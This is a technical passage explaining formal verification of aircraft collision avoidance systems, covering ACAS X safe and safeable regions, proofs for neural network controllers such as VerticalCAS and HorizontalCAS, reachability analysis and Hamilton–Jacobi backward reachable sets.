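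The only starting condition for this proof is S(p). Before the roundabout, the aircraft may turn at any rate, but the model allows free flight only while they are safely separated. The proof therefore doesn't cover encounters in which the aircraft detect each other too late. The model also lets an aircraft change direction instantly when it enters the roundabout, which no real aircraft can do.

Platzer and Clarke (2009), in *Formal Verification of Curved Flight Collision Avoidance Maneuvers*, replaced the instant turn with a flyable one. Each aircraft approaches the circle in a right-hand curve, flies left around it, and leaves in its original direction. They divided the proof into tasks, such as showing that the entry curve ends at the right place within a limited time, that the aircraft stay separated along it, and that the exit is safe.

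The curved entry requires a larger initial separation, because the aircraft can approach each other while they fly it. If neither flies faster than b and the entry takes at most T, the distance between them shrinks by at most 2bT, so an initial separation of p + 2bT is enough. With p = 5 miles, b = 8 miles per minute and T = 1 minute, that is 5 + 16 = 21 miles. The exit has to restore this larger separation before the aircraft can safely repeat the manoeuvre.

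The proof still assumes that both aircraft fly at the same altitude, agree on the centre and turn rate, and begin each phase at the same moment. It therefore doesn't cover an aircraft that starts its entry ten seconds after the other. The flight equations also leave out wind and measurement error.

### Safe regions for ACAS X

The roundabout's designers could change the manoeuvre until they could prove it safe. ACAS X already had a table of several hundred billion combinations, which nobody had designed with a proof in mind. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) therefore worked out which advisories are safe in which states independently of the table, and compared their results with it. They worked with the ACAS X development team and checked a late development version of the airliner system.

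In the model, the intruder flies straight at constant speed, the ownship changes only its vertical speed, and the system has exact information about the state. Under these assumptions, a three-dimensional encounter reduces to a head-on encounter in a vertical plane.

Consider a single advisory to climb at a rate of at least v_f. Let r be the horizontal distance, r_v the closing speed, h the intruder's height above the ownship, and v the ownship's initial vertical speed. Vertical speeds are measured relative to the intruder. The pilot may climb faster than required, so the lowest path that still follows the advisory is the critical one. With an acceleration of a and no delay, its height after t seconds is

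$$H(t) = \begin{cases} vt + \tfrac{1}{2}at^2 & \text{while } t < (v_f - v)/a \\[4pt] v_f t - \dfrac{(v_f - v)^2}{2a} & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

The advisory is safe if the ownship is more than h_p (100 feet) above the intruder whenever the two are within r_p (500 feet) horizontally:

$$\forall t \ge 0:\quad |r - r_v t| \le r_p \;\Rightarrow\; H(t) - h > h_p$$

Suppose that the ownship starts level and has reached the advised climb rate before the aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally. It gains height throughout, so the critical moment is when they first come that close, at t = (r − r_p)/r_v. Substituting this time gives

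$$h < \frac{v_f\,(r - r_p)}{r_v} - \frac{(v_f - v)^2}{2a} - h_p$$

Jeannin and colleagues derived similar formulas for the other cases, such as an ownship that is initially descending. Together, the formulas define the *safe region*, the set of states from which an advisory is safe if the pilot follows it indefinitely. Using the theorem prover KeYmaera, they proved that any sequence of advisories avoids an NMAC if the state is in each advisory's safe region when the system issues it. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) explains why they needed the condition in two forms. The form with "for all t" makes the proof simpler but takes too long to evaluate in an aircraft, while the explicit inequalities are quick to compute.

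The pilot's delay makes a large difference. In the earlier TCAS example, both aircraft fly level and are 25 seconds from closest approach. If they close at 385 feet per second and the advisory is a climb at 1,500 feet per minute with a quarter of gravity, the limits are:

| Pilot's behaviour before following the advisory | The climb is provably safe if the intruder is |
|---|---|
| No delay | less than 454 ft above |
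| Flies level for 3 seconds | less than 379 ft above |
| Flies level for 5 seconds | less than 329 ft above |
| Accelerates up or down by as much as g/3 for 3 seconds | less than 166 ft above |
| Accelerates up or down by as much as g/3 for 5 seconds | more than 151 ft below |

Jeannin and colleagues' model allows the vertical acceleration in the last two rows. With a five-second delay and both aircraft at the same altitude, neither a climb nor a descent passes the test, even though both would work if the pilot flew level during the delay. The formula is correct, but it also covers a pilot who is told to climb and dives for those five seconds first.

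### Comparing the regions with the table

Because the safe regions are formulas, checking one entry of the ACAS X table takes only a little arithmetic and no simulation. Jeannin and colleagues checked every grid point, except for one recently added advisory:

| | Pilot delay of 3 seconds | No delay |
|---|---|---|
| Grid points checked | 648,591,384,375 | 648,591,384,375 |
| Table's advisory safe, or no safe alternative | 633,430,949,641 (97.7%) | 632,951,653,646 (97.6%) |
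| Conflicts, where another advisory was provably safe | 15,160,434,734 (2.3%) | 15,639,730,729 (2.4%) |

The 97.7 per cent includes states in which no advisory passes the test, so it is not the share of safe states. Their inclusion probably also explains why the delay slightly reduces the number of conflicts, since a slower pilot has fewer safe alternatives. The 2.3 per cent is not a collision rate, because the grid is finer where aircraft are close together and weights rare and common states equally.

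Some of the conflicts revealed faults in the table. In one, the intruder was 4,000 feet away and 1,200 feet above the ownship, descending at 3,000 feet per minute while the ownship climbed at the same rate. If both had carried on, they would have passed about 1,020 feet apart vertically. But the table's advisory was "do not climb", and levelling off reduced the separation to 67 feet. Jeannin and colleagues report that the main cause was an inaccurate estimate of the horizontal timing, which the developers then set out to improve.

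Checking the grid points does not show which advisory ACAS X will issue between them, where it interpolates the scores. Suppose that advisories A, B and C score 10, 0 and 6 at one grid point and 0, 10 and 6 at its neighbour. The system issues A at the first point and B at the second, but halfway between them the scores are 5, 5 and 6, so it issues C. Checking only the advisories issued at the two grid points would not test C. Jeannin and colleagues proposed checking whole cells of the table, since the safe regions also apply between grid points, but their published counts cover only the grid points.

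Other conflicts were false alarms. They arose because the safe region requires an advisory to work even if the pilot follows it indefinitely, but ACAS X often starts with a mild advisory and strengthens it later.

### Safeable advisories

Jeannin and colleagues relaxed this requirement in a 2017 extended version of the work. They call an advisory *safeable* if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe. Symbolaris' *Case Study*, the group's own overview, describes the result as covering advisories that are not necessarily safe yet.

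In the TCAS example with both aircraft at the same altitude, "do not descend" is not safe, because the ownship can obey it by flying level into the intruder. But if the system advises a climb five seconds later and the pilot reacts at once, the ownship still clears any intruder less than 329 feet above it. "Do not descend" is therefore safeable for at least five seconds.

The general test must allow for everything the pilot may do in those seconds. It checks the lowest and highest paths that comply with the first advisory. The advisory passes if at least one of these paths avoids an NMAC for the initial period and a suitable second advisory is available when that period ends. The second advisory may be a stronger climb on the lowest path or a reversal on the highest.

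Requiring that a second advisory exists also prevents an empty proof. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) discusses an intermediate model that guarantees safety only until the next decision. If no advisory passes the test at that point, the model has no further runs, so any statement about "every run" is trivially true, even though a real aircraft would keep flying.

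### An intruder that manoeuvres

The earlier ACAS X proofs do not cover an intruder that changes course. Cleaveland and colleagues treat the encounter as a game in which the intruder may choose the worst possible manoeuvre within set limits. A proof in this version of the logic shows that the ownship has a strategy that avoids an NMAC whatever the intruder does within those limits.

In their first game with a manoeuvring intruder, its vertical acceleration can take any value below c in either direction and can change at any time. The ownship has to choose its own acceleration first, because ACAS X does not measure the intruder's. For a climb advisory, the winning strategy is

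$$a_{\text{own}} = \begin{cases} a + c & \text{until the relative climb rate reaches } v_f \\ c & \text{afterwards} \end{cases}$$

Even if the intruder accelerates upwards as hard as it can, the ownship's upward acceleration relative to it is still at least a. The safe region is therefore unchanged, provided the pilot follows this strategy.

The strategy can require a lot of acceleration. If c is one-eighth of gravity, the ownship must accelerate at three-eighths of gravity until it reaches the advised rate. It then keeps accelerating at one-eighth of gravity, which adds about 4,800 feet per minute to its vertical speed over 20 seconds. This model sets no limit on vertical speed. In the later models, the ownship adjusts only when the relative climb rate is about to leave a set range. This avoids unnecessary acceleration, but the ownship must detect that moment immediately.

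Another model lets the intruder vary the closing speed between zero and a maximum. In the TCAS example with an immediate response, raising the possible closing speed from 385 to 500 feet per second lowers the limit for a safe climb from 454 to 317 feet, because the intruder may arrive sooner. Cleaveland and colleagues also proved a safeable version for an intruder that manoeuvres vertically. They left a safeable version for horizontal intruder manoeuvres, and horizontal manoeuvres by the ownship, for future work.

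Each of these freedoms makes the proof longer. The proof for the simplest model, in which the intruder flies straight, had 163 steps and took 18 seconds to check. The proof for the safeable model with a vertically manoeuvring intruder had 2,782 steps and took 23 minutes to check, and people had to simplify much of the arithmetic by hand.

A 2013 proof summarised by Symbolaris covers any number of aircraft, each running its own controller, including new aircraft that approach a manoeuvre in progress without knowing about it. Testing could not establish safety for every number of aircraft, since there is always a larger number to try. A new aircraft must still be safely separated when it arrives, because no controller can restore a separation that has already been lost.

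### Carrying a proof over to a neural network

A neural network has too many parameters for this kind of theorem proving. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer, 2024) avoids this problem by proving that a set of permitted actions, called a *control envelope*, is safe, and then checking that the network only outputs actions in that set.

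A car approaching a slower one provides a simple example. The distance between them is s, the closing speed v, the braking power B, and the time until the next decision T. Braking is always permitted. Any other acceleration a is permitted only if the car could still avoid a collision by braking at the next decision:

$$s - vT - \tfrac{1}{2}aT^2 > \frac{(v + aT)^2}{2B}$$

With s = 30 metres, v = 15 metres per second, B = 6 metres per second squared and T = 0.5 seconds, the car may accelerate at 2 metres per second squared but not at 3. The method then has three steps:

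1. Prove in differential dynamic logic that every controller that stays inside the envelope is safe for an unlimited time.
2. Convert the envelope into a formula that gives the permitted outputs for each state.
3. Use a neural network verifier to check that the network's output satisfies the formula in every state the proof covers.

An open-loop check of the outputs is enough to give a closed-loop guarantee, because the proof about the envelope already accounts for the vehicle's motion.

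Teuber and colleagues applied the method to the VerticalCAS networks, using Jeannin and colleagues' envelope. They considered intruders in level flight within 8,000 feet vertically, with 6 to 40 seconds remaining:

| Previous advisory | Result | Regions with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | Safe | none |
| Do not descend | Safe | none |
| Descend at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 49,428 |
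| Climb at 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 34,658 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,360 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 11,323 |
| Strengthen descent to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 5,259 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 ft/min | Unsafe | 7,846 |

In one counterexample, the network reverses the ownship's advisory from a climb to a descent, which leads to an NMAC six seconds later. The regions vary in size, so their number does not indicate how much of the state space is unsafe. The envelope is also conservative, so in some regions a later advisory might still prevent an NMAC.

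For the two safe results, Teuber and colleagues did not check states in which the network outputs clear of conflict, so a network that gave no alert until it was too late to avoid a collision could still pass. When they also allowed the intruder to climb or descend, they found counterexamples for both previous advisories that had been safe in level flight.

They also trained a network to steer an airship in wind. It performed very well in trials, but the analysis showed it was unsafe in large parts of its input space, because some unlikely wind patterns could make it fail.

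*Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) applies the approach to straight-line driving on a motorway. The proof holds for any parameter values, and the reaction time and braking power may vary within limits during the drive. The resulting conditions can be used either to verify a network in advance or to block its unsafe commands while the car is driving.

### From the model to the aircraft

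Even a correct proof applies to a real encounter only if the aircraft behave as the model assumes. One remedy is to monitor those assumptions in flight. For example, a monitor can detect that the intruder has begun to turn, so a proof that assumes straight flight no longer applies. But the monitor does not provide a safe manoeuvre, and there may be none left by the time it detects the turn.

Software errors can also make an aircraft behave differently from its model. *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (2026) describes a tool that verifies monitoring software, and tests it on an algorithm that checks whether an unmanned aircraft is "well clear" of other traffic. Such a tool can show that the code implements the algorithm correctly, but not that the algorithm's assumptions about the traffic are true.

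Measurement errors are harder to handle, because the ACAS X proofs assume the system knows the state exactly. A proof can include an error bound as another symbolic parameter, but this makes the safe region smaller. In van Beek's simulations at 36,000 feet, the two altimeter biases together gave the relative altitude an error with a standard deviation of about 124 feet, so a margin of two standard deviations would be about 250 feet. In the TCAS example with a three-second delay, a climb is provably safe only if the intruder is less than 166 feet above. With a 250-foot margin, neither a climb nor a descent is provably safe when the altimeters show both aircraft at the same altitude.

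A system that issued only provably safe advisories would therefore have to issue them earlier. Cleaveland and colleagues warn that frequent early advisories can distract pilots and lead them to ignore the system. The proof would then no longer apply, because it assumes that pilots comply.

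## How are sets of starting states followed forward in time?

Reachability analysis is like simulation, but it follows a whole set of states instead of one. The *reachable set* at time t contains every state the system can be in at that time if it starts anywhere in the initial set. If no reachable set up to time T contains an unsafe state, every encounter that starts in the initial set is safe until time T. To use a theorem prover, people usually have to find a formula first, such as one describing the safe regions for ACAS X. Reachability analysis doesn't require such a formula and works directly on a neural network, but its results hold only for the particular speeds and turn rates in the calculation.

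Exact reachable sets have complicated shapes, so programs calculate a simpler set that contains the exact one. This is an *over-approximation*:

$$\hat{R}_t \supseteq R_t$$

If the larger set R̂_t contains no unsafe state, neither does R_t. But R̂_t may contain an unsafe state even when R_t does not, because R̂_t can include states that the system can never reach.

### From one second to the next

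For a controller that issues one advisory a second, the calculation repeats a short cycle:

1. Divide the initial set into small boxes, or cells. Each cell gives a range for every distance and angle.
2. For each cell, bound the network's score for every advisory over the whole cell.
3. List each advisory that could have the best score somewhere in the cell.
4. For each listed advisory, calculate a box that contains every state the cell can lead to after one second of following it.
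5. Check the new boxes for unsafe states, then return to step 2 with these boxes and their advisories.

The bounds in step 2 are usually loose. Each neuron in these networks outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs. Suppose one neuron calculates max(0, x), another calculates max(0, −x), and the score is their sum. For x between −1 and 1, each output lies between 0 and 1, so a program that bounds them separately puts the score between 0 and 2. But the two outputs are never both positive, so the true range is 0 to 1. Splitting the cell at x = 0 makes the bound exact, because one of the neurons always outputs zero in each half.

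### Cells on a decision boundary

If a cell crosses a decision boundary, step 3 lists at least two advisories and step 4 applies each to the whole cell. In the TCAS example, the ownship climbs or descends 460 feet, whichever takes it away from the intruder. When the intruder starts within 100 feet of the ownship's altitude, the actual separation is between 460 and 560 feet, so it exceeds the required 400 feet.

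A single cell that covers all these starting states gets both advisories. The calculation then includes a case in which the ownship climbs towards an intruder 100 feet above it and passes only 360 feet away. TCAS would not issue that climb advisory, but the check fails because the over-approximation no longer records which advisory goes with each starting state.

The remedy is to split the cell. In a cell that extends from 10 feet below the ownship to 10 feet above, the worst false combination still gives 450 feet. Cells entirely on one side of the boundary get only the correct advisory. Some cell always contains the boundary, but in this example the check succeeds if that cell extends no more than 60 feet to either side. If one of the manoeuvres really is unsafe at the boundary, splitting cannot produce a proof.

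### How the errors build up

A cell that starts small may be large by the time it reaches a decision boundary. Some of this growth is real, because nearby encounters can drift apart, but the calculation adds more. One source of this extra growth is *wrapping error*, which occurs when a set rotates and the program encloses it in a new box with sides parallel to the axes.

Suppose that the intruder's position is uncertain within a 100-foot square and the ownship turns at 3 degrees per second. In coordinates fixed to the ownship, the square rotates by 3 degrees each second, and the box around it has to be wider by a factor of

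$$\cos 3^\circ + \sin 3^\circ \approx 1.051$$

After 60 seconds the ownship has turned through 180 degrees, and the true set is again a 100-foot square. By then, a program that draws a new box every second has a box 1,970 feet wide.

Branching is another source of error. If any of five advisories could be issued each second, a single cell could produce 5²⁰ boxes, or about 95 trillion, within 20 seconds. In *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, Clavière, Asselin and colleagues (2020) prevent this by keeping at most five boxes for each starting cell. When there are more, their program merges the two closest boxes that have the same advisory. Merging a box from 0 to 10 feet with one from 90 to 100 feet adds the 80 feet between them.

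Julian and Kochenderfer use a fixed grid, and count a cell as reachable if a new box touches any part of it. If the cells are 100 feet wide and the set moves 150 feet a second, a set from 0 to 100 feet moves to between 150 and 250, which touches the two cells from 100 to 300. A second later, the computed set extends from 200 to 500 feet, while the true one extends only from 300 to 400. The grid makes the set too large, but it limits the number of boxes to the number of cells. The calculation can also give a proof for unlimited time, because once vertical or horizontal separation has been lost and the countdown is at zero, a reachable set that stays the same from one second to the next will stay the same forever.

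Because of these errors, the result is *inconclusive* if the computed set contains an unsafe state. The system may really fail, or the over-approximation may have added a state the system can't reach. The result is also inconclusive if the program runs out of time or memory. Engineers can split the cell further and try again, or simulate encounters that start inside it to look for a real collision.

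### Tubes around simulations

A different approach begins with an ordinary simulation and uses a bound on how fast neighbouring paths separate. If initial differences can grow by at most a factor of e^{Lt}, as in the bound given earlier, every start within a radius r of the simulated one stays inside a tube around its path. The radius of the tube at time t is

$$r(t) = r\, e^{Lt}$$

Suppose the aircraft stay more than 600 feet apart throughout a simulated run. If the radius of the tube around that run never exceeds 100 feet, then aircraft starting from any state in the ball will stay more than 500 feet apart, so one simulation is enough to check them all.

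The number of runs needed depends on how quickly the tube widens. With a growth rate of 0.05 per second, differences grow by a factor of about 20 in 60 seconds, so a final radius of 100 feet requires an initial radius of 5 feet. If distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, each run covers a cell 10 feet wide. A 1,000-foot square then takes 100 × 100, or 10,000, runs. Five dimensions of the same size take 100⁵, or 10 billion, runs, which is nearly 12 days of computing at 10,000 runs a second. Doubling the growth rate raises the factor to about 400, and the 1,000-foot square then needs 4 million runs. At the original growth rate, halving the duration to 30 seconds reduces the number for the square to about 500.

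The bound holds only while all starting states in the tube get the same advisories, so a tube that touches a decision boundary has to branch, just as a cell does.

Chan and Mitra (2017), in *Verifying safety of an autonomous spacecraft rendezvous mission (Experience Report)*, tried this approach on a spacecraft that approaches a satellite in geostationary orbit. It starts at rest relative to the satellite, 900 metres away along one axis and 400 metres along the other, with an uncertainty of 25 metres in each. One controller brings it to within 100 metres, and then another takes over. The thrusters may fail at any time between 120 and 125 minutes after the start, and the spacecraft must then drift without hitting the satellite. The analysis covers about four and a half hours.

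The method has a weakness in the drifting phase. The equations for this phase contain a matrix with some entries equal to 1 and others around 0.00000001. In metres and seconds, the simplest bound for this matrix has a growth rate of about 1 per second, which allows errors to grow by a factor of 10²⁶ in a minute. A speed error of 1 millimetre per second actually shifts the spacecraft's position by only 6 centimetres in that time.

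C2E2, an existing program for calculating tubes, uses tighter local bounds. These depend on the matrix's *condition number*, the ratio between the largest and smallest factors by which it can stretch a vector. If this number is very large, the matrix is *ill-conditioned*, and the bounds can still make the tube widen far too quickly to be useful, even though the spacecraft's actual motion is gentle.

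Chan and Mitra avoided the problem with *star sets*, which they could use because the simplified drift equations are linear. In a linear system, a start halfway between two others leads to a state halfway between their results. For a system with n state variables, n + 1 simulations therefore determine the whole reachable set:

$$\varphi_t\Bigl(x_0 + \sum_i \alpha_i v_i\Bigr) = \varphi_t(x_0) + \sum_i \alpha_i \bigl[\varphi_t(x_0+v_i) - \varphi_t(x_0)\bigr]$$

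Here x₀ is the centre of the initial set, each v_i is a step from the centre in one direction, and each α_i lies between −1 and 1. The spacecraft has four state variables, so five simulations are enough. The formula introduces no error, but it applies only while one linear controller is active. At each switch, the program encloses the star set in a box, which brings back some over-approximation.

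With this method, Chan and Mitra proved that the spacecraft would not hit the satellite if the thrusters failed within the five-minute window. A longer window makes the set of possible states at the start of the drift so large that a proof becomes very difficult. Covering failures between 50 and 200 minutes would therefore take 30 separate analyses. The proof also uses a collision zone with a radius of only 0.1 metres, although they say real satellites measure from about 1 to 100 metres. They acknowledge that a reasonably larger zone would violate the safety requirement.

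They also found that the way the equations are written can cause a false alarm. The computed sets were much larger when they treated thrust as a separate uncertain quantity in the equations of motion than when they expressed it through position and speed. Both versions describe the same motion, but the first leaves out the link between thrust and position. A similar error occurs when a program stores only the range of x, from 0 to 1, and computes the range of x − x as −1 to 1.

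### Proofs for VerticalCAS and HorizontalCAS

Julian and Kochenderfer applied the grid method to their two open systems. In the VerticalCAS analysis, which begins 40 seconds before horizontal separation is lost, the intruder flies level. The initial set covers altitude differences of up to 3,000 feet and ownship vertical speeds of up to 2,500 feet per minute in either direction. It also includes intruders that appear later at the top or bottom of this range. Bounding the networks' outputs on 653,600 cells took 5.5 CPU-hours.

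If the pilot always accelerates at the assumed rate, which is 12.2 feet per second squared for the milder climbs and descents, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when they lose horizontal separation. The proof still succeeds if the acceleration is up to 5 feet per second squared higher or lower, but the guaranteed vertical separation falls to 101 feet, one foot more than the NMAC limit. With a tolerance of 6 feet per second squared, the result is inconclusive.

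This result seems to conflict with the counterexamples that Teuber and colleagues found for VerticalCAS in thousands of regions. The two groups may have used different networks or accelerations, but both results could be correct even if they used the same ones. Teuber and colleagues checked every state within their ranges, whereas a reachability proof covers only states that can arise from its initial set. A dangerous reversal in some state does no harm if the system never reaches that state with that previous advisory.

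HorizontalCAS was harder because turning rotates the sets. Julian and Kochenderfer trained its networks on x and y coordinates, since boxes in distance and angle gave much looser bounds. They divided the states into 74.1 million cells, with headings in steps of one degree. Bounding the outputs of all 40 networks took 14.8 billion queries and 227 CPU-hours.

The initial set contains every intruder position and heading on the grid with 80 seconds left before vertical separation is lost. In each later second, the analysis adds intruders at the edge of sensor range, in case one approaches the ownship's altitude while still far away horizontally. The computed set stops changing 115 seconds after the countdown reaches zero, and from then on the aircraft are always at least 1,046 feet apart. This proves that no NMAC occurs over unlimited time.

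Clavière and colleagues object that the proof applies only to discrete instants, one second apart. In this case the margin is large enough to make up for the gaps. The aircraft close at no more than 385 feet per second, and every moment is within half a second of a check, so between checks the separation can fall by at most 193 feet, which leaves more than 850 feet.

The assumptions about motion are a more serious limit. The proof assumes fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second, an intruder that flies straight, and ownship turns of exactly 1.5 or 3.5 degrees per second. When Julian and Kochenderfer allowed the turn rates to vary slightly, the computed set reached a near mid-air collision (NMAC). With retrained networks that alert more often, the set reached no NMAC when the turn rates varied by 0.2 degrees per second.

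The proof also failed when both aircraft flew at the same speed, because over-approximation let the intruder get closer than it really could, until it reached the ownship. When the measured position could be wrong by up to 5 per cent (1,000 feet at a distance of 20,000 feet), many cells could produce both a strong left and a strong right turn, whatever the previous advisory, so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals. Calculating the possible advisories also took about a hundred times as long.

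Julian and Kochenderfer then asked how late the system could start responding to an intruder. They removed from the initial set all positions from which an intruder might come within 2,000 feet of a straight-flying ownship in less than t seconds. The remaining positions satisfy

$$(x - v_{\text{own}} t)^2 + y^2 > (v_{\text{own}} t + 2000)^2$$

where x is the distance ahead and y the distance to the side. The proof succeeded for t = 24 seconds but not for t = 20. For an intruder directly ahead, these correspond to minimum distances of 11,600 and 10,000 feet. The original head-on encounter, which begins 19,250 feet apart, satisfies the condition that led to a proof.

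### ACAS Xu from 8,000 feet

Clavière and colleagues analysed the ACAS Xu research networks for encounters at equal altitude. Their initial set represents late detection, where the intruder first appears anywhere on a circle of radius 8,000 feet around the ownship, on any heading that takes it inside. The previous advisory is clear of conflict, the ownship flies at 700 feet per second, and the intruder flies in a straight line at 600 feet per second.

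The analysis divides the circle into 629 arcs and the headings into 316 ranges, which gives 198,764 starting cells. It follows each cell for up to 20 seconds, or until the intruder has left the circle. It also bounds the motion between advisories, so it has no gaps in time. If the result for a cell is inconclusive, the analysis halves the cell in x, y and heading to make eight smaller cells, and repeats this once more if necessary.

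After about 12 days on a 24-core computer, Clavière and colleagues had proved 90.3 per cent of the starting states safe. The share was about 75 per cent for intruders approaching from ahead on the left or right, compared with 85 to 100 per cent for other directions. These approaches also took by far the longest to analyse. The study did not establish which of the remaining 9.7 per cent of starting states really fail, so that figure is not a collision rate.

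No network could have achieved 100 per cent on this initial set, because some of its starting states make failure unavoidable. In an exactly head-on encounter, the aircraft close at 1,300 feet per second and would meet after about six seconds. In the model, each advisory takes effect one second after the measurement it depends on. Even an immediate strong turn then leaves only about 485 feet at closest approach, which is inside the 500-foot limit. Such starting states form only a very small part of the set.

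The initial set also fixes the two speeds, which are two of the networks' five inputs. Letting both vary over their full ranges in steps of 5 feet per second would multiply the number of cells by 52,800. If each cell took as long as before, the same computer would need about 1,700 years.

### Splitting in mid-encounter

Newer programs are designed to reduce computation by splitting a problem only where it helps. CLIPPER, from *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026), uses *branch and bound*, which calculates a bound for a whole problem and divides the problem only if the bound is too loose. CLIPPER can also bound several time steps together, which preserves the links between earlier and later states.

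CLIPPER can split the initial cell, the range of a state later in the run, or the input range of a single neuron, as at x = 0 in the earlier example. It picks the split with the largest estimated improvement. In two test problems, splitting both initial and later states made the final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting initial states alone into the same number of pieces.

Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems from a 2025 competition for verifying neural network controllers. The required property holds in eight of these, and CLIPPER proved it in six. It also computed reachable sets for the four problems in which the property is false. By the same count, CLIPPER solved ten problems and the best of the other programs, CORA, solved eight. Three of the tasks involve keeping clear of something or approaching it safely:

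| Task | Starting states | Duration | CLIPPER's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car keeps its distance from a braking car | Car ahead at 90–110 m and 32–32.2 m/s; following car at 10–11 m and 30–30.2 m/s | 5 s | Proved in 0.5 s |
| Robot goes round an obstacle to a target | At rest, anywhere in a square 0.2 m wide | 6 s | Proved in 865 s |
| Spacecraft respects a speed limit while docking | Anywhere in a square 36 m wide; up to 0.28 m/s in each direction | 40 s | Inconclusive |

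For the robot, a second network trained to resist small input changes took only 106 seconds to verify. CORA was faster on both networks, taking 265 seconds for the first and 7 for the second. It encloses states in shapes with slanted sides, which probably reduces wrapping error as the robot turns. None of the programs could verify the docking task or a drone with 12 state variables.

None of these 12 problems is an encounter between two aircraft, so the results do not show how CLIPPER would perform on ACAS Xu. Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the continuous motion with steps of 0.05 to 1 second. Their proofs apply to this stepped motion and would need a further argument to cover the moments between steps.

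### Controllers that use a camera

All the controllers so far receive distances and angles as numbers. Reachability analysis is harder for a controller that uses a camera, because the program first has to bound every image the camera could produce in each state. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) analyses a car that brakes for a stationary obstacle. A neural network generates images from the car's state, and a second network uses these images to estimate the distance to the obstacle. The controller uses this estimate and the car's speed to set how hard the car brakes, and it updates the braking 20 times a second.

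The initial set covers distances from 0 to 60 metres and speeds from 0 to 30 metres per second, divided into 10,000 cells. An earlier method had left 3,868 cells unresolved with greyscale images. Akinwande and colleagues resolved all of them and proved 6,536 cells safe in total, 3,774 of them with the help of a calculation that works backwards from the collision. The other 3,464 cells each contain at least one starting state from which a simulated car hits the obstacle. The analysis took 1,043 hours of computing on graphics processors.

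Uniform random sampling found most of the failing runs before any reachability calculation, probably because failures cover so much of the initial set. At full braking, the model car slows by 7.93 metres per second squared and needs 57 metres to stop from its top speed. For about 32 per cent of the initial set, even full braking comes too late, and the failing cells make up 35 per cent. Finding failures this common is weak evidence that sampling would find rare ones, such as the 8 collisions in a million ACAS Xu encounters.

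For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues trained a new image generator with inputs for physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof can cover a stated range of those conditions. After 550 hours, they had proved 4,677 cells safe and found failures in 3,498. Of the 1,825 unresolved cells, 1,822 had not yet been analysed, so they are not evidence about the controller or the method.

These proofs hold only for images that the generators can produce, and neither guarantees that a real camera's images would fall within the range analysed. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the greyscale generator scored 0.449 against images from a driving simulator and the colour generator scored 0.823, so the complete result comes from the less realistic generator.

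## What does a search backwards from the collision find?

Forward methods need an initial set, and their results apply only to the starting states in it. A backward search starts from the collision and works back in time, looking for the *backward reachable set*, which contains every state that could have led to the collision. Any permitted starting state in this set is a failure, so nobody has to guess beforehand where failures might begin.

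Collision states are also easier to cover than starting states. For ACAS Xu, four squares with 500-foot sides cover the circle in which a near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs. Starting states lie more than 60,760 feet out, and the aircraft can close by up to 2,400 feet in a second, so a ring must be 2,400 feet wide to catch every incoming encounter. That ring has the area of about 3,700 such squares.

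If both aircraft in the original head-on encounter fly straight, the states that reach the collision circle 50 seconds later form a circle of the same size, centred 19,250 feet ahead of the ownship. All of these states lead to an NMAC, so they belong in the backward reachable set. But if the avoidance system would have turned the ownship, some or all of them may not lead to an NMAC and so would not belong in the set.

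### A game between two aircraft

*A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games* (Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin, 2005) assumes that the ownship steers as well as possible and the intruder tries to hit it. The paper's backward reachable set contains the states from which the intruder can force a collision whatever the ownship does.

The method gives each state x a number l(x), which is zero or negative in the unsafe states and positive elsewhere. For aircraft, l can be the separation minus 500 feet. The value V(x, t) is the smallest l that will occur between time t and the final time T if both sides play as well as possible. A collision is unavoidable exactly where V is zero or negative. In the notation of Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, V satisfies

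$$\min\left\{\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + H(x, \nabla V),\; l(x) - V(x,t)\right\} = 0, \qquad V(x,T) = l(x)$$

$$H(x, \nabla V) = \max_u \min_d\; \nabla V \cdot f(x,u,d)$$

Here f gives the rates of change of the state, u is the ownship's control, d is the intruder's, and ∇V points in the direction in which V rises fastest. The ownship picks the control that raises V fastest, and the intruder picks the one that lowers it fastest. The term l − V keeps V from exceeding l, as it must, because the smallest future separation cannot be larger than the present one. A computer starts with V = l at time T and works backwards.

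The TCAS example illustrates such a set. The ownship can end up D + |h| feet from the intruder vertically, where h is the initial height difference and D is the distance the ownship can move in the time left, so an NMAC is unavoidable if this sum is less than 100 feet. With a five-second pilot delay and an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, D is about 4 feet when 6 seconds remain, so every intruder within 96 feet of the ownship's altitude is too close. With 8 seconds left, D is 36 feet and the limit is 64 feet. D reaches 100 feet with about 10.5 seconds left, and with more time than that the ownship can escape.

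Mitchell and colleagues' main example is a chase between two vehicles that move in a plane at constant speed and can turn only at a limited rate. Placing the evading vehicle at the origin, facing along the x axis, leaves three state variables. These are the pursuer's position (x, y) and its relative heading ψ:

$$\dot x = v_b\cos\psi - v_a + a y, \qquad \dot y = v_b \sin\psi - a x, \qquad \dot\psi = b - a$$

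where v_a and v_b are the speeds of evader and pursuer, and a and b their turn rates. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the components of ∇V, the only part of H that depends on the evader's choice is

$$a\,(p_1 y - p_2 x - p_3)$$

The evader should therefore turn as hard as it can, left if the bracket is positive and right if it is negative. Where the bracket changes sign, the best turn reverses direction, as the best vertical manoeuvre does in the TCAS example.

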